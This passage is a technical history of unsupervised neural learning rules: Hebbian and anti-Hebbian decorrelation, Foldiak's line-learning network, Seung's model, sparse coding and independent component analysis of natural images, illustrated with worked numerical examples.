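In the 1980s other modellers tried to build layers whose units duplicate one another as little as possible, the opposite of a Kohonen map. They combined Hebbian rules, which raise the weight between two units that are active together, with anti-Hebbian rules, which lower it. Most of these networks were designed to decorrelate their units, meaning to remove linear pairwise correlations between them, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence. Whether a network ended with a definite feature in each unit depended on what its designers had added to decorrelation.

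### Units in order of variance

Suppose a unit's output y is the weighted sum of its inputs xⱼ. The plain Hebbian rule changes each weight by γ y xⱼ, where γ is the learning rate. Larger weights give a larger output, which gives larger changes, so the weights grow without limit. Von der Malsburg's program dealt with this by rescaling the weights after every step. In 1982 Erkki Oja put the limit into the rule itself:

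Δwⱼ = γ (y xⱼ − y² wⱼ)

The second term shrinks all the weights by the same proportion and keeps the length of the weight vector close to 1. If the inputs average zero, the weights settle on the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

For example, a unit might receive two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If its weights start at (1, 0), their average change is proportional to (0, 0.6). The second weight grows because the unit follows the first input, and the second input tends to rise and fall with it. Learning stops at (0.71, 0.71), where the output has a variance of 1.6. A layer of such units would be redundant, because every unit would learn the same weights, apart from their sign.

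Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, avoided this by giving each unit a rank:

Δwᵢⱼ = γ yᵢ (xⱼ − Σ yₖ wₖⱼ), with the sum over units k = 1 to i.

The first unit follows Oja's rule. The second applies the same rule to what remains of the input after the first unit's contribution is subtracted, much as Mozer's second pool did a year later. In the example, the second unit learns (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 0.4. Sanger proved that, from random starting values, the weights converge with probability 1 to the principal components in order of decreasing variance.

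These axes are fixed only because the sum stops at i. If every unit subtracted the contributions of all the units, any rotation of a stable set of weights would also be stable, as Williams had found in his own network. Sanger judged a layer by the error of a linear reconstruction, which doesn't determine the axes either, because every set of weights that spans the same space gives the same error. The ranking lets the designer drop the units with the smallest variance.

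In 1990, Jeanne Rubner and Klaus Schulten built a similar ranking into a network's lateral connections. Each unit sends these connections only to units later in the order, and an anti-Hebbian rule adjusts them until the outputs are uncorrelated. The first unit, which receives no lateral input, learns the direction of largest variance. Each later unit learns the direction of largest variance that keeps its output uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

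Each unit in such a layer has its own feature, but for images it is seldom one a person would pick out. For example, four pixels in a row might each have variance 1, with correlations of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at a distance of two and 0.73 at a distance of three.

| Unit | Weights on the four pixels | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 0.65, 0.28, −0.28, −0.65 | 0.31 |
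| 3 | 0.51, −0.49, −0.49, 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.28, −0.65, 0.65, −0.28 | 0.06 |

The first unit measures overall brightness, the second compares left with right, and the others respond to finer alternations. Every unit uses all four pixels, and none detects a step at one place, because the correlations depend only on the distance between pixels. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, found the same pattern in photographs of trees and leaves. The principal components of their 12 by 12 pixel patches were waves covering the whole patch, in order of increasing spatial frequency. Sanger did report that his rule could produce fields qualitatively similar to those in the primate retina and visual cortex. But where image statistics are the same at every position, a localised field has to come from something that varies with position, such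 as a window over the input.

### Uncorrelated units with free axes

Without a ranking, nothing distinguishes one unit from another. Barlow and Foldiak (1989), in *Adaptation and decorrelation in the cortex*, considered this symmetric case, in which units inhibit one another and an anti-Hebbian rule sets the strength of the inhibition. For two units the equations are

u₁ = x₁ − v u₂ and u₂ = x₂ − v u₁, with Δv = α u₁ u₂.

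These are Hartline and Ratliff's equations for the horseshoe crab without the thresholds, except that the network learns the coefficient. With the two inputs from before, v starts at zero, rises as long as the outputs are positively correlated, and stops at 1/3. The first output is then 1.125x₁ − 0.375x₂, the second is 1.125x₂ − 0.375x₁, and their correlation is zero.

Each unit still mainly follows one input because it was wired that way, not because learning has isolated a feature. Suppose instead that the inputs are the 45-degree mixtures of two independent features with equal variance, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. These mixtures are already uncorrelated, so v stays at zero on average and each unit still carries a mixture.

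The general argument takes two lines. Let u be a list of outputs with mean zero and covariance matrix ⟨uuᵀ⟩ = I, which means that all units have variance 1 and no two are correlated. Let v = Ru, where R is any rotation, so that RRᵀ = I. Then

⟨vvᵀ⟩ = R⟨uuᵀ⟩Rᵀ = RRᵀ = I.

The rotated outputs meet the condition exactly as well as the originals. Decorrelation that also gives every unit the same variance is called whitening, and the two correlated inputs of the example have infinitely many whitened codes. Here are three of them:

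| Solution | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by variance | 0.56x₁ + 0.56x₂ | 1.12x₁ − 1.12x₂ |
| Symmetric | 1.19x₁ − 0.40x₂ | −0.40x₁ + 1.19x₂ |
| First unit copies x₁ | x₁ | −0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ |

In every row, both units have variance 1 and their correlation is zero. The lateral network above gives the symmetric row once its outputs are scaled up by 5 per cent. A network that maps a 144-pixel patch to 144 units has 20,736 weights. Whitening imposes 10,440 conditions on them, which leaves 10,296 degrees of freedom.

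Bell and Sejnowski compared two of these solutions on the same photographs. The principal components spread over the whole patch, whereas the symmetric solution gave every pixel its own small centre-surround filter, identical to the others apart from position. Both solutions produced uncorrelated outputs, but neither produced edge detectors. Bell and Sejnowski concluded that correlations alone are not enough to predict localised edge detectors.

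Decorrelation can still explain how cells that already have features interact. Dong modeled orientation-selective cells in the visual cortex with feedback connections that learn until the outputs are uncorrelated. The model assumed the cells' orientation selectivity and fitted psychophysical data on orientation contrast and adaptation with one free parameter.

### Foldiak's network

In 1990 Peter Foldiak combined anti-Hebbian inhibition with units that are either on or off. A course handout, University of Miyazaki's *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2010), sets out the model. While an input is present, each unit's activity changes gradually according to

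dyᵢ/dt = f(Σ qᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ yⱼ − tᵢ) − yᵢ, where f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−λz)).

The q are weights from the inputs, the w are inhibitory weights between units (zero or negative), and tᵢ is the unit's threshold. A large λ makes f close to a step. Once the activities have settled, the network rounds them to 0 or 1 and applies three rules:

- Input weights, Hebbian: Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ (xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)
- Lateral weights, anti-Hebbian: Δwᵢⱼ = −α (yᵢ yⱼ − p²)
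- Thresholds: Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p)

The designer chooses p, the fraction of inputs for which each unit should be on. A unit's threshold rises when it fires more often than this and falls when it fires less often. The lateral rule strengthens the inhibition between two units if they fire together at a rate above p², the rate expected of two independent units that each fire at rate p, and weakens it if the rate is below p². If p is 1/8, inhibition strengthens by 63α/64 whenever both units fire and weakens by α/64 otherwise, so the changes cancel on average when both fire for one input in 64. The rule for the input weights is close to Rumelhart and Zipser's. Each weight settles at the probability that its input is on when the unit is on.

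A small example shows how these rules separate two features. Suppose each feature is present in one input out of ten, independently of the other, and a unit has a weight of 0.51 on the first and 0.49 on the second. With a threshold below 0.49, the unit fires when either feature is present, which happens in 19 per cent of inputs. With a threshold above 0.51, it fires only when both are present, which happens in 1 per cent. If p is 0.1, the threshold moves to between 0.49 and 0.51, where the unit fires exactly when the first feature is present. The Hebbian rule then moves the weights towards 1 and 0.1, so the small initial difference makes the unit a detector for the first feature.

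A second unit with the same preference would fire together with the first on 10 per cent of inputs, against a target of 1 per cent, so the inhibition between them would grow until one of them changed. The target rate matters as much as the inhibition. With p at 0.19, a single unit could settle on "either feature" and stay there. The designer sets this target firing rate, and it determines what a unit detects, as the size of the pool did in Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments.

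### Lines and letters

Foldiak's best-known experiment used an 8 by 8 grid with 16 possible lines, eight horizontal and eight vertical. Each line appeared independently with a probability of 1/8, and a pixel where two lines crossed was no brighter than the other pixels on a line. The network had 16 units and a target rate of 1/8. According to *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005), Foldiak's figures show the weights after 0, 400, 800 and 1,200 presentations. By the end, each unit detected a different line.

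The network did not need training pictures that showed a line on its own. The pictures contained two lines on average, and 61 per cent contained at least two. A winner-take-all layer could not have represented each line in those pictures separately, because it has only one active unit at a time.

The units needed inhibition to detect their lines correctly, as well as to stay different from one another. A unit that has learned one horizontal line has weights of 1 on its eight pixels and about 0.23 elsewhere, which is how often a pixel outside the line is on. The line alone gives the unit a drive of 8. Four vertical lines without it give 10.6, since each crosses the horizontal line once and covers seven other pixels. No single threshold on this drive lets the unit respond to its own line and ignore those four, and a purely linear layer cannot make this kind of decision. A suitable threshold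 exists if the units for the vertical lines each subtract more than about 0.64.

The second experiment used a network with 120 input pixels and 16 units. Its inputs were 82 printed characters in a workstation font, presented as often as they occur in English text. After training, the 82 characters produced only 48 different patterns of activity. For instance, the letters k, B, R and F all switched on the same two units. Each character activated between zero and four units, and the more common characters activated fewer, as in the economical code that Barlow described in 1961.

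伊達 also gives the information measures. The characters carry 4.34 bits on average, and the output patterns preserve 4.22 of them, so the merged characters must mostly have been rare. Counted as separate sources, the pixels carry a total of 24.14 bits, a redundancy of (24.14 − 4.34)/4.34 = 4.56. The same calculation for the 16 units gives 5.86 bits and a redundancy of 0.39. The network removed most of the redundancy and lost little information without having a unit for each letter. These measures would be the same whatever the individual units detected.

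### Conditions of the line result

The line experiment differed from linear decorrelation in four ways: the units had thresholds, they had a low target rate, the pictures consisted of independent parts, and there were exactly as many units as parts. The target rate also equalled the frequency of the lines. A designer who knew less about the pictures could not have matched the network to them so well. Later work has tested some of these conditions more than others.

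Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, tested a network in which each unit adjusted both its threshold and the slope of its response. With 20 units and 20 possible bars, each unit learned a different bar. When they varied one parameter at a time, the network still learned all the bars with target rates from 0.02 to 0.12 and with inhibition scaled by factors from 0.8 to 4, but it failed at factors of 0.5 and 6. The target rate therefore does not have to match the frequency of the bars closely, at least when there are as many units as bars, as there were in these tests.

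Harpur (1997) varied the density of the pictures in his doctoral thesis, which includes experiments where each line appears with a probability of 0.3 or 0.9. At 0.9, a pixel in a grid of rows and columns stays dark in only one picture in a hundred. Harpur extended his originally linear network with explicit rules for how overlapping parts combine.

Inhibition can replace thresholds that track a unit's average activity. In *Sparse coding with a somato-dendritic rule*, Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) let the amount of inhibition on a unit determine whether its input weights strengthened or weakened. A unit that won the competition strengthened the weights that had driven it, while a unit that received strong input but lost weakened the weights responsible for that input. This network learned selective fields without a fast threshold rule. When Drix and colleagues fixed the inhibitory weights,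 however, all the units learned the same unselective field. The inhibitory weights also had to learn much faster than the input weights, or the fields alternated between selective and unselective.

All these networks retain a nonlinear response. Drix and colleagues describe Foldiak's model as the first of a family that combines competition with nonlinear Hebbian learning, in which strong responses have a disproportionate effect. In 1982, Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro had published an earlier rule of this kind, which strengthens weights when a unit responds above its recent average and weakens them when it responds below. Such a rule is sensitive to structure in the input beyond correlations, and only that structure can determine the axes that whitening leaves free. Later, de Brito and Gerstner went further with a theory of learning in which input correlations have no effect.

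Photographs are a harder test of the condition that parts be independent, because their parts aren't known in advance. Falconbridge, Stamps and Badcock (2006), in *A Simple Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network Learns the Sparse, Independent Components of Natural Images*, showed that slightly modified versions of an early Hebbian and anti-Hebbian network could extract such components from filtered photographs. The fields were localised and oriented, like those Bruno Olshausen and David Field had obtained in 1996 with an explicit sparseness penalty. According to Gerhard and colleagues, Falconbridge's group set the slope of the units' response by hand to get a suitable distribution of activity. Gerhard and colleagues got similar fields with 100 units and an automatic adjustment, but only for target rates between 0.002 and 0.008, well below the range that worked for bars.

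These results support a limited version of the claim about single units. Local competition can learn the parts of an image without labels, and the same rules work on artificial lines and photographs. But not every unit learns a part. In Drix and colleagues' network, trained on photographs of monuments, two units responded to uniform brightness or darkness and about a dozen to broad gradients.

### Parts or wholes

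Everyone agrees on what the parts are in images made of lines, but a handwritten digit could reasonably be treated as a single feature or as a combination of strokes. In *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory neurons*, Seung (2019) produced both kinds of feature from the same images by changing one parameter.

His network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and 64 excitatory units that inhibited one another through five inhibitory units. It saw each of 60,000 images of digits once. If xᵢ is the activity of excitatory unit i and uₐ is the brightness of pixel a, the weight between them changes in proportion to

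xᵢ uₐ − γ Wᵢₐ − κ Σ Wᵢᵦ, with the sum over all pixels b.

Weights cannot fall below zero. The γ term reduces each weight by a fixed fraction, which Seung compares to a flat tax. The κ term subtracts the same amount from every weight on the unit, like a regressive tax, and so eliminates the weak ones. The units learned fragments that resembled pen strokes when γ/κ was 5, and fields that looked almost like entire digits when it was 50.

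A simplified example shows why. Suppose that, when a unit is active, the average product of its activity and a pixel's value is 1.0 for four pixels in one stroke and 0.4 for sixteen other pixels of the same digit. A pixel's weight survives only if this average exceeds κ times the unit's total weight. At a ratio of 5, this threshold settles at 0.44, so only the four stroke pixels stay connected. At a ratio of 50, it settles at 0.15, so all twenty pixels stay connected.

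Here, competition among the inputs to a single unit determines whether it learns parts or wholes. A separate setting, p/q, controls competition between units by limiting how similar the activities of two excitatory units may be. Lowering p/q from 2/3 to 1/3 made their activity sparser. Seung kept it at 1/3 when he compared strokes with digits, so units under the same pressure to differ can learn either kind of feature.

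Drix and colleagues' network also learned pen strokes from handwritten digits, as sparse autoencoders had done. They suggest this agreement makes sense if strokes are the independent components of the digits. That may be right, but Seung's sparse, competing layer, whose input weights compete less, learned whole digits from the same data. The five inhibitory units in his network learned no selective feature. All of them were active for every image, although the excitatory units relied on their inhibition to become different from one another.

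## Sparse coding of natural images, 1987 to 2008

Foldiak knew the parts of his pictures because he had made them from sixteen lines, but nobody can list the parts of a photograph of a forest this way. A code with few active units can reveal the parts of natural scenes only if those scenes have sparse structure, meaning that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one scene.

### Sparse structure in photographs

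Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, looked for this structure in six photographs from England and Greece of scenes without buildings or roads. He compared codes he had designed himself and did not train a network. The codes were all based on Gabor functions, which are short stretches of a wave that fade out in every direction. A unit with such a function responds to one place, one orientation and one range of spatial frequencies.

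Field explained the choice with a row of 18 pixels. Eighteen numbers describe the row completely, and they can be either the pixel values or the strengths of nine sine waves and nine cosine waves that run along the whole row. A pixel has an exact position but covers all frequencies, while a wave has an exact frequency but covers all positions. Gabor functions lie in between, and the designer can make them narrower in space, which makes them broader in frequency. An image of 65,536 pixels gets about 65,536 units whichever functions are chosen, so any economy has to come from how active the units are.

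Field found that the tuning of simple cells in V1 suited these six images well, if the goal is to convert higher-order redundancy into first-order redundancy. For example, the values in a row of eight pixels, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, are redundant because each one is a good guide to its neighbour. Storing the first value and then the seven differences gives 0, followed by 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The redundancy is now in the single units, each of which is nearly always zero, so only a small part of the population has to be active to transmit the picture.

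Field's earlier argument used six photographs, too few to establish a general law, and he wrote that he wasn't offering a proof. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) repeated the argument with 55 calibrated scenes and distinguished more sharply between compact and sparse distributed codes. A compact code, such as principal components, describes the input with fewer units. A sparse distributed code keeps the same number of units, and each has the same probability of responding across all images but a low probability of responding to any one image. Requiring equal probability excludes codes in which one unit is always on and the others never are.

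Field proposed kurtosis as a measure of sparseness. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a unit's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Researchers usually subtract 3, so that a Gaussian distribution scores zero. A unit that is at +1 or −1 in a tenth of inputs and at zero otherwise then has a kurtosis of 7, and one that is active in one input out of 23 has a kurtosis of 20. In the 55 scenes, kurtosis peaked when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

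That is good evidence that natural images suit units of this type. It does not show whether a network would learn such units, since Field chose the functions himself.

He located the sparse structure in the phase spectrum of the image, which records how the waves that compose it line up. At an edge, waves of many frequencies line up at one place. Correlations between pairs of pixels determine how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, illustrated this with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart and generated a new picture with the same statistics. It contained no lines. When they instead matched the statistics of whole blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, the new picture contained short oriented pieces of line. So a learning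 rule that depends only on pairwise correlations cannot learn the structure that defines an edge.

### What a rotated code costs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned Field's argument into a learning algorithm. They treat an image I as a sum of basis functions φᵢ, where a basis function is the pattern that one unit adds to the reconstruction. The activity aᵢ of unit i sets how much of its pattern to add, and it can be negative, so the same unit represents an edge and its photographic negative. The algorithm minimizes

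E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels and the last one over the units. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a cost for activity, whose weight λ the designer chooses, and σ is a scaling constant.

Rotating the activities, and rotating the basis functions to match, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the error term favors no particular axes. Only S can favor some axes over others. Olshausen and Field tried the absolute value of x, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) for S, with similar results. The penalties below are for two units whose activities form a vector of length 1, with λ and σ set to 1.

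| Direction of the vector | Activities | Absolute value | log(1 + x²) | −e^(−x²) | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along an axis | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.69 | −1.37 | 1 |
| At 30 degrees | 0.87, 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.78 | −1.25 | 1 |
| At 45 degrees | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.81 | −1.21 | 1 |

All three of their penalties are lowest when the vector lies along an axis and highest when it lies halfway between two axes. The squared penalty in the last column, which they did not use, is the same in every direction.

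This comparison is for a single vector, but a network's penalty is averaged over all its inputs. If the two features from the 45-degree example at the start each have strength 1, the absolute-value penalty when one appears alone is 1 for the aligned code and 1.41 for the rotated one. When both appear, it is 2 for the aligned code and still 1.41 for the rotated one, because their sum lies along a rotated axis. If each feature appears independently in a tenth of the inputs, the average penalty is 0.20 for the aligned code and 0.27 for the rotated one. The aligned code's average stays lower than that of the 45-degree rotation until each feature appears in about 59 per cent of inputs.

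George Harpur pointed out to Olshausen and Field that the penalty can also be read as a prior belief about how the activities are distributed, so that minimizing E finds the most probable activities given that prior. The absolute value corresponds to a distribution that falls off exponentially on either side of zero, and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution. Both have a sharp peak or long tails that a Gaussian lacks. Because the penalty is a sum over units, the prior also assumes that the units are statistically independent. The algorithm therefore assumes that images have independent causes, one per unit, each usually absent, but it assumes nothing about what those causes look like.

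### Finding the activities and changing the patterns

For each image the basis functions stay fixed while the activities change until E reaches a minimum:

daᵢ/dt = η [bᵢ − Σ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)], with the sum over all units j.

The first term, bᵢ, measures how well the image matches unit i's basis function, and is calculated by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding the products. Cᵢⱼ is the same sum for the basis functions of units i and j, so it measures how much they overlap. The last term pushes each activity towards zero, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. With the penalty log(1 + x²), this push is large relative to weak activities and small relative to strong ones, so weak activities shrink towards zero and strong ones change little. For example, with the constants set to 1, the push is 0.20 at an activity of 0.1 and 0.38 at an activity of 5.

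Once the activities have settled, each basis function changes by

Δφᵢ = η_w ⟨(I − Î) aᵢ⟩,

where Î is the reconstruction, η_w is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for an average over many images. It is a Hebbian rule, but it works on the residual, the part of the image that the reconstruction has missed.

A layer with one unit and two pixels is enough to show one learning step. Suppose the basis function is (0.8, 0.6), the image is (1, 0) and a constant 0.1 pushes the activity towards zero. The dot product of the basis function and the image is 0.8, so the activity settles at 0.7. The reconstruction is then (0.56, 0.42), which leaves a residual of (0.44, −0.42). Multiplying the residual by the activity and a learning rate of 0.1, then adding the result to the basis function, gives (0.83, 0.57), which is slightly closer to the image.

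Mozer's pools also learned from residuals, but one after another, whereas here all the units share one residual. In Williams's linear network and in Sanger's analysis, this sharing left the axes free to rotate, and the same would be true here if λ were zero. The learning rule itself does not favour particular axes. The preference comes from the activities, which the penalty moves towards the axes before the weights change.

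A network could keep lowering the penalty, without changing any reconstruction, by making its basis functions longer and its activities smaller. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each basis function so that all the activities kept the same variance. The adjustment also keeps every unit in use, much as giving units equal shares of wins did in competitive learning.

### Known components, then photographs

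Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on pictures whose components they knew. In the first set, each pixel was active independently, with small values much more common than large ones. In the second, the components were gratings that filled the picture, and in the third they were overlapping Gabor functions. Starting from random values, the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases.

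These tests take up little of the paper, but they matter for the question of single units. The units came to detect whichever components were sparse, pixels in one test and gratings in another. The algorithm therefore has no built-in tendency towards small oriented patches, and if photographs produce such patches, the reason lies in the photographs. The tests were also favourable to the algorithm, because the experimenters had made each picture by adding up sparse, independent components, as the cost function assumes.

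The main experiment used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. A filter first flattened the spectrum, much as whitening does, because the lowest frequencies would otherwise dominate the squared error. It also removed the very highest frequencies, where the pixel grid produces artefacts. The network had 192 basis functions with random starting values, and S was log(1 + x²). The basis functions were stable after about 400,000 presentations, with one weight update for every hundred.

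The great majority of the basis functions had become small patches of alternating light and dark stripes at a definite orientation. The exceptions were the low-frequency functions, which spread over much of the image patch. Together the functions covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. They had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Olshausen and Field gave figures for simple cells of about 1.5 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 2.

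| Averaged over all units | Random basis functions | Learned basis functions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the activity | 4.6 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Kurtosis of the activity | 7 | 20 |

The learned code left a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. Random basis functions (left-hand column of the table) have no recognisable meaning, yet their activities already had a kurtosis of 7, as high as that of a unit that is at +1 or −1 in a tenth of inputs and at zero otherwise. The penalty makes the activities sparse whatever the basis functions are, so a kurtosis of 7 in an unknown network would not be enough to infer that its units detect anything. Learning raised the kurtosis to 20, because edges let the network describe the same images with less activity.

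A unit's basis function can differ from the stimulus that drives it. Olshausen and Field tested this by presenting single spots at every position and recording each unit's response. The receptive fields they mapped had the same form as the basis functions but were somewhat smaller, because a unit's response also depends on the activity of the other units.

### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

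That dependence comes from the term Σ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ in the equation for the activities. Each active unit j subtracts from unit i an amount equal to j's activity times the overlap of their basis functions. This is lateral inhibition, and its weights follow from the basis functions that the units have learned. Units with no overlap don't affect each other.

In a simplified example, two units have basis functions of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, such as two edges at slightly different angles. Activities are positive or zero, and the penalty is the absolute value of the activity, scaled so that it subtracts a constant 0.1 from an active unit. The image is exactly the first basis function, so the matches are b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.8. The second unit therefore has a strong drive even though its own pattern isn't in the image.

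Without inhibition, each unit would apply the threshold of 0.1 to its own drive, and the activities would be 0.9 and 0.7. With inhibition, the first unit settles at 0.9 and reduces the second unit's drive by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. That leaves 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the second unit stays at zero.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Squared error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
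| Threshold and inhibition | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |

An experimenter recording from the second unit would report that it responds well to the first edge in one case and does not respond to it in the other, although the unit's basis function is the same in both. The second unit would stay silent at any overlap below 1, because the first unit leaves a tenth of its pattern unexplained and the match between that remainder and any other pattern is less than 0.1.

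The effect resembles winner-take-all competition, but it depends on the image. If the image is the sum of both basis functions, each at strength 1, both drives are 1.8 and both units settle at 0.94. A winner-take-all layer could keep only one of them active. In a sparse coding network, the designer sets the penalty on activity, but the number of active units depends on the image. Sparse coding therefore avoids Spratling and Johnson's objection to networks that activate the same number of units for every stimulus.

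Basis functions must overlap when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more basis functions than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined this case. Because the basis functions are not linearly independent, infinitely many sets of activities produce the same reconstruction, and the penalty determines which set is used. Only the functions that a particular image needs become active. A unit's response is therefore not a weighted sum of the pixels, and Olshausen and Field proposed this nonlinearity as an explanation for the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had found in simple cells.

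For example, a two-pixel image might have three basis functions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). These are three ways to reconstruct the image (1, 1):

| Activities of the three units | Absolute-value cost |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsest code uses only the third unit. The first unit would represent the left-hand pixel at full strength if the image were (1, 0), but it is inactive for (1, 1), where that pixel is just as bright. If the third unit is removed from the dictionary, the first unit responds again. Its basis function stays the same, but what its activity indicates about the image depends on which other units the dictionary contains. The number of units in Rumelhart and Zipser's pools had a similar effect, but by changing the weights themselves.

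In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (1997), Lewicki and Sejnowski derived a learning algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries by treating the dictionary as a probabilistic model of the data. On this view, the aim of adding basis functions is to approximate the distribution of the data better, not to give every feature its own unit, although that may be a result.

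Olshausen and Field had solved their equation with a standard numerical method, and under the smooth penalty log(1 + x²) weak activities become small without reaching zero. In 2008 Christopher Rozell, Don Johnson, Richard Baraniuk and Bruno Olshausen published a version that a circuit of simple units could carry out, the locally competitive algorithm. It takes the dictionary as given and finds the activities. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ and an output aᵢ, and, leaving out a time constant,

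duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σ Gᵢⱼ aⱼ, with the sum over all other units j.

Gᵢⱼ is again the overlap. For a positive state uᵢ, the output is uᵢ − λ above the threshold λ and exactly zero below it. A unit below its threshold inhibits no other units. In the two-edge example, both states begin to rise, the first unit crosses its threshold sooner, and its inhibition brings the second unit's state back down to 0.08.

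For two units that are both above the threshold, the first settles at

u₁ = b₁ − G (u₂ − λ).

This is Hartline and Ratliff's equation for two ommatidia, with the overlap replacing the measured coefficient of inhibition and λ replacing the threshold at which inhibition begins. The coefficient depends mostly on the distance between two receptors in the horseshoe crab, but on the similarity between two units' patterns in the locally competitive algorithm. This difference is enough to turn a circuit that sharpens contrast into one that selects among competing descriptions of an image.

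The threshold rule determines which penalty the circuit minimizes. Subtracting λ from a unit's state corresponds to penalizing the absolute value of its activity. If a unit above its threshold instead outputs its whole state, the penalty is essentially a fixed amount for each active unit. In the example, the first unit then settles at 1 instead of 0.9, and the second unit's state falls to zero.

### Independent components

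Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge detectors without a reconstruction error or an explicit sparseness penalty. Their method, independent component analysis, starts from the assumption that an image is a mixture of statistically independent sources and tries to undo the mixing. Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from their four photographs of trees and leaves and whitened them. Each of 144 units then formed a weighted sum uᵢ of the whitened pixels and passed it through a smooth curve that runs from 0 to 1, yᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ)). The learning rule changes the matrix of weights W to increase the joint entropy of the y values:

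ΔW ∝ (I + ŷuᵀ) W, where ŷᵢ = 1 − 2yᵢ and I is the identity matrix.

Since the patches were already white, the weights that this rule finds should be close to a pure rotation. Decorrelation leaves the choice of rotation open, and the training makes that choice. It stops when the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is zero for every pair of different units. If uᵢ replaced 2yᵢ − 1, the condition would require only decorrelation, which every rotation satisfies.

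The nonlinear version doesn't hold at every angle. Suppose each input contains one of two sources, equally often, at a strength of 3. If the units are rotated by 30 degrees from the sources, their activities are 2.60 and −1.50 for the first source and 1.50 and 2.60 for the second. The products are −3.90 and 3.90, so the units are uncorrelated. For the first unit, 2y₁ − 1 is 0.86 at an activity of 2.60 and 0.64 at 1.50. Multiplying these values by the second unit's activities gives −1.29 and 1.65, with an average of 0.18, so the weights keep changing. At 0 degrees, where each source has its own unit, all the products are zero. They also cancel at 45 degrees, but any small deviation from that angle sends the weights towards one of the aligned solutions.

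After 30 passes through the data, most of the 144 filters were localized and oriented. The results were much the same with random starting weights and with unwhitened data, though training on unwhitened data took much longer. One filter responded to the overall brightness of the patch, and some were small checkerboards. Most of the filters had a high spatial frequency, unlike those of Olshausen and Field, which covered a wide range of scales.

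Bell and Sejnowski compared the kurtosis of three codes on the same patches:

| Code | Typical filter | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Wave across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | Single pixel against its surround | 4.5 |
| Independent components | Local edge | 10.04 |

Apart from scaling, these codes are nearly rotations of one another. They have the same number of units and contain the same information, and each unit is a weighted sum of pixels, with no inhibition or threshold to make the activities sparser. The difference between about 4 and 10 therefore comes almost entirely from the direction of the axes. In Olshausen and Field's comparison, the same penalty acted on both the random and the learned code, so Bell and Sejnowski's comparison is cleaner evidence that natural images themselves make activities sparser along some axes than others.

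The edge filters' outputs also came closer to independence than those of the other two codes. Two units are independent if the joint distribution of their activities is the product of their separate distributions, and only the edge filters roughly met this condition. The method does not guarantee independence, because an exactly independent code for a set of images might not exist, and the algorithm might not find one that does.

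Two different objectives thus led to similar filters on different photographs, but both methods assume sparseness, which makes their agreement less significant. Bell and Sejnowski's method makes this assumption, as they acknowledged, because the curve they used suits sources with sharp peaks and long tails. They suggested that the two networks use different means to find what may be the sparsest possible activities. Independent component analysis in this form needs as many units as input dimensions and an invertible weight matrix, whereas Olshausen and Field's network can have an overcomplete dictionary and can ignore directions in which the images hardly vary.

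The features that appear in the units also depend partly on the filter applied to the images beforehand. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on their own photographs, the basis functions looked like long edges across the patch. The same algorithm produced small Gabor patches at several scales when they ran it on Olshausen's images with his filter.

A decade later, researchers still disagreed about how much efficiency a visual system gains from edges. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge noted in *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2009) that some studies had found the higher-order correlations in natural images to be generally insignificant, while others credited independent component analysis with an extra gain of more than 100 per cent. The kurtosis figures show a clear preference for certain axes, but this is compatible with either a small or a large reduction in redundancy.

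### Where the designer puts the axes

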